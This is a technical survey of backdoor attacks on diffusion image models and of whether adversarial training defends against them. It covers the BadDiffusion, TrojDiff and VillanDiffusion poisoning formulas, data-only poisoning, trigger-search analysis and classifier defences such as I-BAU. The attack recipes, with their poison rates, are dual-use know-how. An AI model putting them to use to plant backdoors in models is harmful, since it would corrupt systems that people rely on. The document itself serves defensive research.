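# Adversarial training as a defence against backdoors in diffusion models

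## Diffusion models, backdoors and adversarial training

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise over many steps. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker chose. A diffusion model with a backdoor generates normal images unless the input contains the trigger, in which case it generates the backdoor target, the output the attacker wanted. Adversarial training comes from work on image classifiers. At each training step, an algorithm searches for the small change to the input that increases the model's error most, and the model then learns from the changed input. It is unrelated to the contest between generator and discriminator in generative adversarial networks (GANs).

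A backdoor trigger is a change to the input that makes the model go badly wrong. Adversarial training searches for the worst such change, so it might find the trigger, and further training might then remove the model's response to it. It is unclear whether this works, partly because classifiers and diffusion models do different jobs, and partly because defenders often start work after the backdoor is in place. Most published work covers only part of the idea. Some researchers search a suspect model for its trigger and then repair the model, while others train diffusion models adversarially with no backdoor present.

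### How a diffusion model learns to remove noise

The standard recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, and goes by the initials DDPM. Take a clean training image x_0 and a timestep t between 1 and T, where a higher t means more noise. Draw Gaussian noise ε of the same size as the image, with mean 0 and variance 1 at every pixel, and mix the two:

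x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

ᾱ_t is the product of α_1 through α_t, where α_t = 1 − β_t and β_1 to β_T are a schedule of small noise variances. It falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t rises. Ho and colleagues set T to 1,000 and increase β linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02, which makes √ᾱ_T about 0.006, so almost nothing of the image remains at the last timestep. The formula also gives the image at any noise level directly, without simulating the levels before it, which reduces the computation needed for training.

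The network inside the model, the denoiser ε_θ, takes x_t and t and predicts the noise. Its weights θ minimise the average squared error over random images, timesteps and noise draws:

L(θ) = E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

Predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the clean image, because x_t and ε determine x_0 through the mixing formula. *A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* (2026) works through this equivalence. The squared error in the implied clean image equals the squared error in the noise multiplied by (1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t, which is tiny at low timesteps and reaches roughly 25,000 at T = 1,000. Generation starts at high timesteps, so a small error in the predicted noise early on produces a very large error in the implied image.

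To generate an image, the sampler draws x_T from N(0, I), the Gaussian with mean zero and unit variance, and walks down from t = T to t = 1:

x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · (x_t − (β_t/√(1 − ᾱ_t)) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) + σ_t · z

Each step subtracts a little of the predicted noise and, except at the last step, adds fresh Gaussian noise z scaled by a fixed number σ_t.

The usual yardstick for the result is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced. Real and generated images go through Inception, an image-recognition network, and a Gaussian with mean m and covariance C summarises the network's features for each set. FID is the distance between the two Gaussians:

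FID = ‖m_1 − m_2‖² + Tr(C_1 + C_2 − 2(C_1C_2)^½)

A lower FID is better. The score depends on the reference images as well as the model, so FIDs from different studies are hard to compare. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, DDPM scored 3.17 against the training images and 5.24 against the test images.

### How BadDiffusion plants a backdoor

The running example here is BadDiffusion, the attack that Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, presented as the first study of backdoors in diffusion models. The attacker picks a trigger g, such as a grey box or a stop sign, and a target image y, such as a picture of a shoe. For each poisoned example the attacker stamps the trigger onto a clean image, which gives a picture r that equals g where the trigger sits and the clean image everywhere else. The attacker then changes the noising formula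 for those examples:

x′_t = √ᾱ_t · y + (1 − √ᾱ_t) · r + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The target y replaces the clean image, and the new middle term grows as the target fades. The formula gives the plain target at t = 0 and noise centred on r, instead of on zero, at t = T. The reverse process goes from the trigger plus noise to the target.

The denoiser follows that path only if it removes r along with the noise, so the attacker changes the loss as well. Clean examples keep the ordinary loss. For poisoned ones, after a little algebra on the published version, the loss is

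L_p = ‖ε + c_t · r − ε_θ(x′_t, t)‖², with c_t = √(1 − ᾱ_t)/(1 + √α_t)

Because α_t is always close to 1, c_t is close to half of √(1 − ᾱ_t), so at high noise levels the denoiser learns to predict the true noise plus about half of r. The ordinary sampling step then subtracts exactly enough of r to reduce its weight from 1 − √ᾱ_t to 1 − √ᾱ_{t−1}, and none is left after the last step. An attacker can therefore generate the target without changing the sampling procedure, by starting from N(g, I) instead of N(0, I).

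*TrojDiff* (2023), a related attack, also ties its targets to a Gaussian with a shifted mean, and it can target a whole class of images as well as a single picture. Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), who also wrote *BadDiffusion*, later treated that attack as a special case of a wider family in *VillanDiffusion*. BadDiffusion's outputs were much further from the target with one of the faster samplers that add no fresh noise. They explain that these samplers need the denoiser's output to include about twice as much of r.

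### What the attack achieved

Researchers commonly measure attack success in two ways. When the target is one fixed picture, they report the mean squared error (MSE) between that picture and the model's output on a triggered input, where a value near zero means the attack works. When the target is a kind of content, such as a cat in place of a dog, they report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that produce the backdoor target. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of nine attacks and four defences, divides the measures in this way and uses an image classifier or the language model GPT-4o to measure ASR.

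Chou and colleagues took a clean CIFAR-10 model that Google had released and fine-tuned it for 50 epochs at different poison rates (the share of training examples the attacker has altered). They tried two triggers with five targets each. The ranges below cover all ten pairs.

| Poison rate | MSE to target, with trigger | FID, without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (clean model) | 0.106 to 0.338 | 14.83 |
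| 5% | 0.051 to 0.166 | 8.09 to 9.92 |
| 10% | 0.0026 to 0.0095 | 7.42 to 10.98 |
| 20% | below 0.001 | 7.68 to 12.86 |
| 50% | below 0.0001 | 7.68 to 20.10 |

They conclude that a 5% poison rate is enough in most settings. This overstates the results for fine-tuning, where the error at 5% is still around half of what a clean model gets by chance, and the attack becomes reliable only at 10%. The claim holds better for models trained from scratch, where 5% poisoning brought the error below 0.0001 for both targets they tried, though FID worsened to about 18. On CelebA-HQ, a set of larger face photographs, the attack needed 20% poisoning with a pair of glasses as the trigger and a cat as the target.

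Clean image quality stayed normal and even appeared to improve, though some of the improvement may reflect 50 more epochs of training. The paper mentions a control in which the clean model was fine-tuned on clean data for the same time, but it gives the control's FID as about 28.59 and calls this better than 14.83, which cannot be right because lower FID is better. The safe conclusion is that a user could not detect the backdoor from FID. Lin and colleagues independently reran the attack with a 10% poison rate and a different target image, which took a little over an hour of computing. They got an MSE of 0.02 and an FID of 18.21, somewhat weaker than the original results, but the backdoor still worked.

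*TooBad* (2026) first optimises the trigger while the large model stays frozen, which allows a much lower poison rate than in earlier attacks and a trigger too faint to see. It describes the attacker's problem as a trade-off among attack strength, poison rate, stealth and training time.

A serious objection to this whole line of work is that software draws the starting noise on the victim's own machine, where an attacker cannot reach it. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) argues on this ground that noise triggers have little practical value, and proposes models that produce subtly bad images at a rate the attacker sets, with no trigger to insert. The objection has less force when the user supplies a picture for the model to work on. Chou and colleagues also tested image repair, where the model fills in damaged parts of a photograph, and found that a stop sign in the photograph was enough to make the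 model produce the target.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial examples are inputs that look almost identical to ordinary ones but make a classifier fail. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a cheap way to make them, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input x, with correct label y, and moves every pixel by the same small amount b in whichever direction raises the loss:

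x_adv = x + b · sign(∇_x L(θ, x, y))

FGSM needs only one gradient computation to make an adversarial image. With b, the maximum change to each pixel, set to 0.25, a network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images of handwritten digits whose pixels run from 0 to 1. After training on a mixture of clean and FGSM images, the same kind of network misclassified 17.9%. Networks trained on random noise of the same size still misclassified 86% to 90% of the adversarial images. The authors attribute this to random noise mostly pointing in harmless directions. These networks were classifiers, but the result is a reason not to assume that a denoiser resists chosen perturbations merely because it was trained on a great deal of random noise.

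Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the practice into a single objective:

min over θ of E_(x,y) [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The set S holds the perturbations δ that the defence must withstand, typically all those that change each pixel by at most a perturbation budget b. The inner search looks for the δ in S that gives the highest loss for the current weights. The outer loop then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at that δ, and the two alternate throughout training. If the loss ends up small for every δ in S, no perturbation in S can fool the model, but this guarantee does not extend to perturbations outside S.

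FGSM is a one-step attempt at the inner search. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size s, and after each one uses a projection Π to bring the result back inside the budget:

x^{k+1} = Π(x^k + s · sign(∇_x L(θ, x^k, y)))

PGD finds stronger perturbations, but each step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that gradient search gets close to the worst case. Under the strongest attack they tried, their best networks kept 89% accuracy on handwritten digits but only 46% on CIFAR-10. Robust training also needed larger networks than ordinary training.

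An adversarial perturbation exploits a flaw that nobody put in the model deliberately, whereas a trigger exploits one that the attacker built in during training. The attacker searches for a perturbation once the model is finished, usually starting afresh for each image. A trigger works on every input and produces one chosen result rather than just any error. It also need not be small. BadDiffusion's standard grey box, for example, covers about a fifth of a CIFAR-10 image.

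This makes the tight clustering of PGD's results less reassuring for backdoors. Mądry and colleagues say that their experiments do not rule out isolated points of much higher loss that gradient methods fail to find. They studied models that nobody had tampered with. A planted trigger could be such a point, and it could also lie outside the budget.

### Two defenders

A defender's options depend largely on when they get involved. Someone who trains a model on untrusted data controls the loss, the noising formula and every update, so they can train adversarially from the first step. Someone who downloads a finished model can only repair it, either by finding the trigger or by training the model further without knowing the trigger.

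BadDiffusion belongs to the second case. The attacker trains the model with a changed loss and publishes the weights, and the user accepts the model if its FID looks right. Chou and colleagues keep this scenario in *VillanDiffusion* but also give the user some of the clean training data, which the user would need to repair the model. BadDiffusion itself poses little threat to a defender who runs the standard training code, because poisoned images alone cannot introduce its shifted noising formula. *VillanDiffusion* goes further and states that traditional data poisoning does not work on diffusion models.

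In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) altered only the training set, not the loss or the sampler. They stamped a small pattern onto images from other classes and relabelled those images as the target class, such as garbage trucks. They then trained Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model, on a ten-class photograph set with 10% of the images poisoned. When prompted for a garbage truck, the model produced something else with the pattern on it in 54% of images. Another 19.4% showed a garbage truck with the pattern, although no real garbage truck in the training set carried it, and 26.1% were normal. On the other prompts, the FID was almost the same as a clean model's, at 22.88 or 22.94 depending on the pattern, compared with 22.91. Most of the generated images with the pattern still showed the right object when less than about 5% of the training set was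 poisoned, but most showed the wrong object above that level.

Unlike BadDiffusion, this attack produces bad images when a user types an ordinary class name, and the stamped pattern appears in the output. The starting noise contains no trigger, so a defender would not find one by searching it. Adversarial training from the start would not remove the mislabelled images either, and the outer loop would still fit them like any others.

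The attack may also be fragile. When Lin and colleagues reran it with varied, realistic captions instead of the simple "A photo of a [class name]", it reached an ASR of only 34.1% and severely degraded the model's general quality, with an FID of 105.2. They suspect the captions were the cause. However, *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) describes a data-only attack on ControlNet, an add-on network that steers a frozen diffusion model. The attacker controls a small part of the training data and takes no part in the training.

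## Theory: what the min-max objective becomes for a denoiser

Mądry and colleagues' min-max objective works with any loss, but it doesn't specify the correct output for a perturbed input. For a classifier, the correct output is the original label, because a slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat. Robust training therefore often pushes the network to make the same prediction with and without the perturbation, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes. This invariance target is wrong for a denoiser, which has to separate an image from whatever has been added to it.

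### The right output moves with the perturbation

Take a noisy image x_t, which the mixing formula builds from a clean image x_0 and noise ε, and add a perturbation δ:

x_t + δ = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · (ε + δ/√(1 − ᾱ_t))

The clean image is unchanged, so the perturbation δ counts as part of the noise, and the correct prediction becomes ε + δ/√(1 − ᾱ_t). This is the equivariance target, because the output shifts by the perturbation divided by the noise's standard deviation.

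A single pixel shows how the equivariance and invariance targets differ. Suppose its clean value is x_0 = 1, with √ᾱ_t = 0.6, √(1 − ᾱ_t) = 0.8 and ε = 0.5. Its noisy value is 0.6 · 1 + 0.8 · 0.5 = 1.0, and a perturbation of 0.2 raises that to 1.2. The equivariance target is 0.5 + 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. Solving the mixing formula for the clean value then gives (1.2 − 0.8 · 0.75)/0.6 = 1, which is correct. Under the invariance target, the prediction stays at 0.5 and the clean value comes out as (1.2 − 0.8 · 0.5)/0.6 = 1.33. The error of 0.33 is larger than the 0.2 perturbation because solving for the clean value divides by √ᾱ_t.

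Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Diffusion-Based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness*, show that this target follows from the ordinary min-max rule. They write the denoiser's loss as a function of its input and the clean image:

ℓ(x_t) = ‖ε_θ(x_t, t) − (x_t − √ᾱ_t · x_0)/√(1 − ᾱ_t)‖²

Replacing x_t with x_t + δ gives the equivariance target automatically. As the input changes, adversarial training holds the clean image fixed for a denoiser, just as it holds the label fixed for a classifier.

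Briglia, Mirza and colleagues (2026), in *Why Adversarially Train Diffusion Models?*, tried the invariance target anyway and got unusable images, with an FID of 356.9 on CIFAR-10. Their own method keeps the ordinary loss and adds a penalty:

λ_t · ‖ε_θ(x_t + δ, t) − [ε_θ(x_t, t) + δ]‖²

Here δ is already in units of the noise, so the network's input shifts by √(1 − ᾱ_t) · δ, and λ_t weights the penalty. The penalty compares the model's perturbed and unperturbed predictions, whereas Wang and colleagues compare the perturbed prediction with the true noise. Briglia and colleagues therefore rely on the ordinary loss to keep the unperturbed prediction accurate.

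Keeping the old target does less harm when the perturbations are random. Wang and colleagues use as a baseline an earlier method that adds Gaussian perturbations to the input but still trains the denoiser to predict the original ε. It improved image quality in some of their tests. This may be because the denoiser still removes nearly all the noise. If the perturbation is a tenth as large as the noise, the best prediction at the noisiest timestep is the total noise divided by 1.01, which leaves only about 1% of the total noise. An invariance penalty is much harsher because it penalizes any change in output.

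The equivariance target has a cost of its own. A denoiser does not know x_0, and some changes to a noisy picture look like a different picture rather than like more noise. Suppose that pixel values follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the spread that Briglia and colleagues give for CIFAR-10. The denoiser with the lowest average error on ordinary inputs then treats this fraction of any perturbation as noise:

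(1 − ᾱ_t)/(1 − ᾱ_t + 0.25 · ᾱ_t)

That is almost 100% at the noisiest timestep, 88% at the noise level of the pixel example, and only 4% when ᾱ_t = 0.99. Real pixels are correlated, so the exact figures would differ for photographs. Strict equivariance requires 100% everywhere, which erases real detail at low noise levels. Briglia and colleagues warn of this over-smoothing and shrink the perturbation budget as the noise falls. With their settings, each pixel value can change by 1 − ᾱ_t plus a random allowance between 0.016 and 0.063.

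### From robust optimisation to adversarial training

Wang and colleagues wanted to fix a mismatch between training and generation, not to stop attackers. The denoiser trains on noisy versions of real images, but during generation it receives the output of its own previous step, which contains small errors that can build up. Training on the model's own intermediate outputs would remove the mismatch, but producing them for every update takes too much computation.

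They assume instead that these outputs stay close to noisy real images. Their measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. Let q be the distribution of noisy real images and p_θ the model's denoising step. Distributionally robust optimisation trains the model against the worst input distribution q̃ within a fixed distance κ of q:

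min over θ of Σ_t max over q̃ of KL(q̃(x_t | x_{t+1}) ‖ p_θ(x_t | x_{t+1})),

subject to KL(q(x_{t+1}) ‖ q̃(x_{t+1})) ≤ κ and q̃(x_t) = q(x_t)

The last condition means that, however the input shifts, the correct denoising step leads back to ordinary noisy images. Wang and colleagues derive a guarantee from this objective that if the worst-case loss is at most κ at every timestep, and the starting noise is within κ of the correct distribution, then the generated images are within κ of the real ones. Their bound for standard training gets worse with every denoising step.

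Searching over all nearby distributions is impractical, so they turn the problem into one about perturbations. Their Theorem 1 states that some perturbation δ_t, which depends on the image and the noise, makes the robust problem equivalent to this one:

min over θ of Σ_t E ‖ε_θ(x_t + δ_t, t) − ε − δ_t/√(1 − ᾱ_t)‖²

This is noise prediction with the equivariance target. The theorem says that a suitable δ_t exists, but not how to find it. Proposition 6 then limits its size. The absolute values of δ_t's entries add up to at most b with a probability of at least 1 − √(2(1 − ᾱ_t)/b). On this basis, Wang and colleagues replace the unknown δ_t with the worst perturbation inside a budget b:

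min over θ of Σ_t E [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ b of ‖ε_θ(x_t + δ, t) − ε − δ/√(1 − ᾱ_t)‖²]

The abstract describes robust optimisation and adversarial training as equivalent, which overstates what the paper proves. Theorem 1 covers only the version with the unknown δ_t, and the final replacement is proposed without proof. The proof also has a gap, because it requires q̃ to keep both the ordinary distribution of x_t and the ordinary Gaussian rule for getting from x_{t+1} to x_t when x_0 is known. If these conditions are taken literally, only the unshifted distribution satisfies both, so the worst-case search has nothing to vary. The argument is therefore better read as a motivation for the final objective than as a derivation of it.

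Proposition 6 is also weak at the noisiest timestep, which matters most for noise triggers. There 1 − ᾱ_t is almost 1, so the bound is uninformative unless b is above 2, and it reaches 95% only at b = 800. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so a total change of 800 averages 0.26 per value, on a scale from −1 to 1. The choice of norm also matters, although Wang and colleagues note that any norm will do because each one bounds the others. For an image of this size, the sum of absolute values can be 55 times the Euclidean length.

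Their paper does not discuss backdoors, and its guarantee would not rule out a backdoor because it concerns images generated from ordinary starting noise. A backdoored model can generate those just as well as a clean model can.

The robust objective itself comes closer to covering triggers. If 99% of inputs are ordinary and 1% carry a trigger, the KL divergence from the ordinary distribution to this mixture is at most about 0.01, however large the trigger is. A worst-case search over distributions would therefore include rare triggered inputs, at least in principle. Limiting the perturbation budget loses this coverage, because Proposition 6 shows only that δ_t is probably small, and a rare, large trigger is one of the exceptions.

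### What the inner search should maximise

The equivariance target specifies what the outer loop should teach the model, but a defender must still choose what the inner search maximises. Wang and colleagues maximise the denoising error, measured against the equivariance target. Briglia and colleagues maximise the change in output, ‖ε_θ(x_t + δ, t) − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖², even though their outer loop minimises the equivariance error. A defender looking for backdoors could also search for inputs that produce a known target image or make all the generated images alike.

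We can use the published formulas to calculate how denoising error and change in output should behave at a BadDiffusion trigger, though we have not measured either. Let r be the pattern that the attacker adds to the starting noise ε. At the noisiest timestep the target image barely contributes, so the input is about ε + r.

At this timestep, a clean denoiser is trained on inputs that are almost pure noise, so its best prediction is the input itself. Given ε + r, it outputs about ε + r if it treats the shifted input like ordinary noise. Chou and colleagues train the backdoored denoiser to output ε + c_t · r instead, and c_t is about one half here, so it outputs about ε + r/2.

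The equivariance target here is ε + r. The clean denoiser meets it almost exactly, while the backdoored one misses it by r/2, a squared error of ‖r‖²/4. Measuring the change in output instead reverses the ranking, because adding r changes the clean denoiser's output by r (‖r‖² when squared) but the backdoored denoiser's output by only r/2 (‖r‖²/4).

*Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) uses the same factor of one half when searching DDPM models for a pattern that shifts the output in proportion to itself. *TERD* (Mo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) criticises one half as a compromise between a factor of 1 for BadDiffusion and 0 for TrojDiff. But the formula in *TERD*'s table gives about 0.5 for BadDiffusion, so *Elijah*'s value is right for that attack.

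Other attacks lead to different outputs. In *VillanDiffusion*, Chou and colleagues double the trigger term for samplers that add no fresh noise, which brings the output to about ε + r. TrojDiff trains the denoiser to output plain ε, as Mo and colleagues show in their comparison of the attacks. The table gives the approximate values at the noisiest timestep and omits a factor by which TrojDiff can also rescale the noise.

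| Model | Output for input ε + r | Squared equivariance error | Squared change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | ε + r | 0 | ‖r‖² |
| BadDiffusion | ε + r/2 | ‖r‖²/4 | ‖r‖²/4 |
| VillanDiffusion, samplers without fresh noise | ε + r | 0 | ‖r‖² |
| TrojDiff | ε | ‖r‖² | 0 |

If the inner maximisation searches for the perturbation that changes the output most, it would move away from a BadDiffusion or TrojDiff trigger, because a harmless pattern of the same size changes the output more. TrojDiff's loss is in effect an invariance target at the trigger, so adversarial training with that target would reinforce the backdoor's response instead of removing it.

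Equivariance error is the better choice, but it can also miss a backdoor. A VillanDiffusion backdoor built for samplers without fresh noise is indistinguishable from a clean model at the noisiest timestep. It can only be detected at less noisy timesteps, where the poisoned inputs also contain part of the target image, which the defender does not have. Even for BadDiffusion, the signal fades quickly as the noise falls. At the noise level of the pixel example, a poisoned input contains 0.4r. Removing all of it would require 0.5r in the output, but the attack trains the denoiser to output 0.4r, so the squared error is only 0.01‖r‖², a twenty-fifth of its value at the noisiest timestep.

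Searching for a known target image helps only a defender who can guess the target, such as a company worried about one particular picture. A match would not prove a backdoor exists, since a clean model can also produce something close to many ordinary pictures from well-chosen noise. A trigger has to produce the target from many noise draws, so the search would need to average over them.

Measuring loss of diversity requires no such guess. An and colleagues generate a batch of images with a suspected trigger and compute the average distance between pairs, which they call the uniformity score. A backdoor with one fixed target brings the score close to zero. They use the score alongside a measure of image noise to judge a pattern they have already recovered, because clean models also tend to produce poor images when given such a pattern. As Mo and colleagues point out, TrojDiff can have many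 varied target images, and the score could miss that kind of backdoor. Using the score as an inner loss would also take more computation than using the equivariance error. Each search step would have to generate several images and compute gradients through all their denoising steps, whereas the equivariance error needs one forward and one backward pass per example.

### Why gradient ascent can miss the trigger

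A high loss at the trigger is useful only if the search gets there. A second calculation shows how a backdoor can stay out of reach. Suppose that all poisoned examples add the same pattern r, and consider the denoiser with the lowest possible training loss at the noisiest timestep. For an input x, it outputs x − w(x) · r/2, where w(x) is the probability that x came from a poisoned example. If the input contains a fraction a of the trigger, so that x = ε + a · r, then

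log(w/(1 − w)) = (a − ½) · ‖r‖² + r·ε + log(p/(1 − p))

where p is the poison rate and r·ε is a random term with mean zero and standard deviation ‖r‖.

A trigger that changes 600 of the 3,072 values by 0.5 each, about the area of BadDiffusion's grey box, has ‖r‖² = 150. At a poison rate of 10%, the right-hand side is about −77, give or take 12, when the input contains no trigger, so w is practically 0. With the full trigger it is about +73, so w is practically 1. The change in w happens at around half the trigger's strength. Near δ = 0 the loss is almost flat in the trigger's direction, so the gradient contains almost no information about the trigger. The search would have to find roughly half the trigger by chance before the gradient began to help.

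A fainter trigger leaves the loss steeper around ordinary inputs, but it also works less reliably. If ‖r‖² were only 4, w would typically be about 1.5% without the trigger and 45% with it. The attacker wants inputs with and without the trigger to be easy to tell apart, and making them so flattens the loss around ordinary inputs.

Random starting points help little, because in 3,072 dimensions a random perturbation as large as the trigger typically contains about 2% of it.

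The perturbation budget can be too small to include the trigger. Wang and colleagues start from δ = 0 and take three or five steps of length at most 0.5. If they measure length over the whole image, their perturbation has a length of at most 2.5, while the example trigger has a length of about 12. Briglia and colleagues allow a change of about 1 in every pixel value at the noisiest timestep, which is enough for any pattern with values between −1 and 1. But they take only one gradient step from a random start to increase the change in output, and that change is smaller at a BadDiffusion trigger than at a harmless pattern of the same size.

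The search can also find large equivariance errors that no backdoor caused. At low noise levels, even a good clean denoiser is far from equivariant, because it has to preserve detail in the image. A search that covers all timesteps will find these errors, and training against them would reduce image quality without changing the model's response to the trigger.

Real networks are smoother than this ideal denoiser, so gradient methods may still work on them. An et al. and Mo et al. both recover approximate triggers by gradient descent, so the networks they tested must have useful gradients. But their losses also use knowledge of how existing attacks shift the output, which a general worst-case search does not have. The starting point also matters, because Mo et al. found that their more precise search, which runs through several denoising steps, worked less well from random noise than from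 a rough trigger estimate produced by a simpler search.

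## Experiments on classifiers: when adversarial training removes a backdoor and when it does not

Since 2020, researchers have tested adversarial training against backdoors in image classifiers. Their experiments show the practical effect of the problems above, such as a trigger outside the perturbation budget or a gradient search that never reaches it. The outcome depends largely on when the defence starts. Adversarial training from the first step on poisoned data can weaken or strengthen a backdoor. Adversarial fine-tuning of a finished model on clean images usually weakens the backdoor, but often only temporarily.

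### The dispute over training on poisoned data

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, reported that adversarial training makes backdoors more effective. They used a clean-label attack, stamping a 3×3-pixel pattern onto images that already belonged to the target class, so that no label was wrong. They poisoned 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set and trained one network normally and another against PGD perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel value. The attack success rate (ASR) was 64.1% on the normal network and 99.9% on the adversarially trained one, whose accuracy was also lower (79.3% against 90%). With only 1% of the images poisoned, adversarial training raised the ASR from 15.2% to 88.9%. It also raised the ASR on handwritten digits and on ImageNet.

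Weng and colleagues explain this by what each network learns to rely on. A normal classifier uses many faint patterns that predict the class but that a small perturbation can erase. Adversarial training makes those patterns useless, so the network relies on sturdier cues, such as a bold patch that appears only with one class. The paper's meta-reviewer at NeurIPS (2020) suggested presenting the result as this narrower claim about triggers that agree with the label, rather than as a general trade-off. One of the paper's results fits the explanation poorly, because a trigger that only removed the blue from a small region, a much less sturdy cue, also became more effective, with the ASR rising from 33.5% to 72.4%.

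*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) varied the budget, the kind of perturbation and the trigger. Besides the usual changes to pixel values, it tested spatial perturbations, which bend the image slightly by moving pixels. The table gives some of its CIFAR-10 results for a small checkerboard patch (clean labels, 0.5% poisoned) and for a faint Hello Kitty picture blended over the whole image (5% poisoned).

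| Trigger | Perturbations in training | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | None | 94.8% | 100% |
| Patch | Pixel values, up to 12/255 | about 80% | 100% |
| Patch | Pixel values, up to 16/255 | about 70% | near 0% |
| Patch | Spatial, budget 0.025 | 84.2% | 3.0% |
| Blended picture | None | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Blended picture | Pixel values, up to 4/255 | 87.2% | 4.6% |

For the patch, the attack success rate rose with the pixel budget up to 12/255 and fell at larger budgets. Weng and colleagues had used 8/255 on CIFAR-10, within the harmful range, so the two sets of results agree where they overlap. Gao and colleagues call the earlier findings incomplete for this reason.

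The shape of the trigger explains much of the remaining difference in results. A patch trigger, such as a black-and-white checkerboard, changes a few pixels by a large amount. A perturbation budget of 8/255 lets each pixel move by only 3% of its range, which is too little to hide the checkerboard, but spatial perturbations distort it. Slight distortion does not remove a trigger picture spread over the whole image, and spatial training left its attack success rate at about 80%. Small changes to every pixel can counteract this kind of trigger.

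However, the budget does not have to cover the whole trigger. In the 2023 journal version, Gao and colleagues state that the blended picture makes up 10% of each image, so it can change a pixel by up to about 25/255. A budget of 4/255 still brought the ASR close to zero. The perturbations may only need to make the trigger an unreliable cue. They can fail to do this if the attacker poisons enough data, as spatial training did when relabelled, patched images made up 10% of the training set.

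A defender who does not know the trigger can combine pixel and spatial perturbations in adversarial training. Against seven attacks on CIFAR-10, this lowered the average attack success rate from 97.2% to 2.4%, but accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 75.9% to 56.2%. Gao and colleagues also designed an attack to defeat this defence, and it failed. This is weak evidence of safety, because the attack succeeded at most 48.7% of the time against an undefended network, and they tested it only against pixel perturbations.

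Random noise was much less effective than adversarial perturbations. With Gaussian noise that reduced accuracy to about the same level as adversarial training did (86.9%), the blended trigger still had an attack success rate of 56.9%, compared with 4.6% after adversarial training.

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, also report protection, but mostly from a different method. They split each training batch in two and perturb one part so that training on it would make the network misclassify the other. They then train the network on both parts with the correct labels, so it learns to resist poisoned data rather than perturbed test images. Against an attack that hides its patch until test time, this reduced the ASR from 55.6% to 24.8%, or to 3.3% when they trained against a stronger type of poisoning.

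Visible patches were harder to defend against. Geiping and colleagues stamped a 4×4 patch, either noise or a Firefox logo, onto 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images and compared several ways of choosing the patches used in adversarial training.

| Patches used by the defence | ASR, noise trigger | ASR, logo trigger | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 79.7% | 17 minutes |
| Optimised to be the worst case | 62.7% | 79.9% | about 6 hours |
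| Cut from other training images | 25.8% | 25.6% | 17 minutes |

Searching for the worst patch took about 20 times as long as cutting patches from other images and gave almost no protection. Geiping and colleagues say the worst patch seems difficult to find by optimisation. A min-max defence can therefore do worse than random variation when its inner search is poor, even if it searches over the right kind of perturbation.

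An inner search can also help a defender find the poisoned data. In *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran PGD on the training images of backdoored classifiers. Images with a trigger generally took more steps to change class than clean images, and at least 40% of those that changed went to their true class. The defence relabels the images that take the most steps with the classes PGD produced, then retrains the network. It needs access to the poisoned training set.

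### I-BAU: one perturbation for every image

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, start from a finished classifier and a small set of clean images. Their method, I-BAU, changes Mądry and colleagues' objective so that a single perturbation δ must raise the loss on all n images at once, as a trigger would:

min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ b of H(δ, θ), where H(δ, θ) = (1/n) Σ L(θ, x_i + δ, y_i)

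The search pushes the classifier away from the correct labels y_i, so the defender does not need to know the attacker's target. Zeng and colleagues first tried ordinary alternation, in which an existing algorithm finds a universal perturbation δ and the network then trains on it. Over 20 runs, the attack success rate (ASR) fell slowly and erratically. They attribute this partly to the algorithm, which adds up perturbations made for separate images that can cancel out, and partly to ordinary adversarial training, which treats δ as fixed when it updates the weights. Treating δ as fixed is justified only if δ actually maximises the loss.

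I-BAU instead repeats these steps:

1. Set δ to zero and take several gradient steps that raise H, keeping δ within the budget.
2. Estimate how δ would move if the weights changed.
3. Update the weights using a gradient that includes this movement.

If δ(θ) is the perturbation that the search finds for weights θ, the gradient in step 3 is

∂H/∂θ + (dδ/dθ)ᵀ · ∂H/∂δ, with dδ/dθ = −(∂²H/∂δ²)⁻¹ · ∂²H/∂δ∂θ

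The first term is the ordinary adversarial-training gradient, and the second corrects for the movement of δ. Together they form the implicit hypergradient. An iterative solver approximates the correction without building the large matrix of second derivatives.

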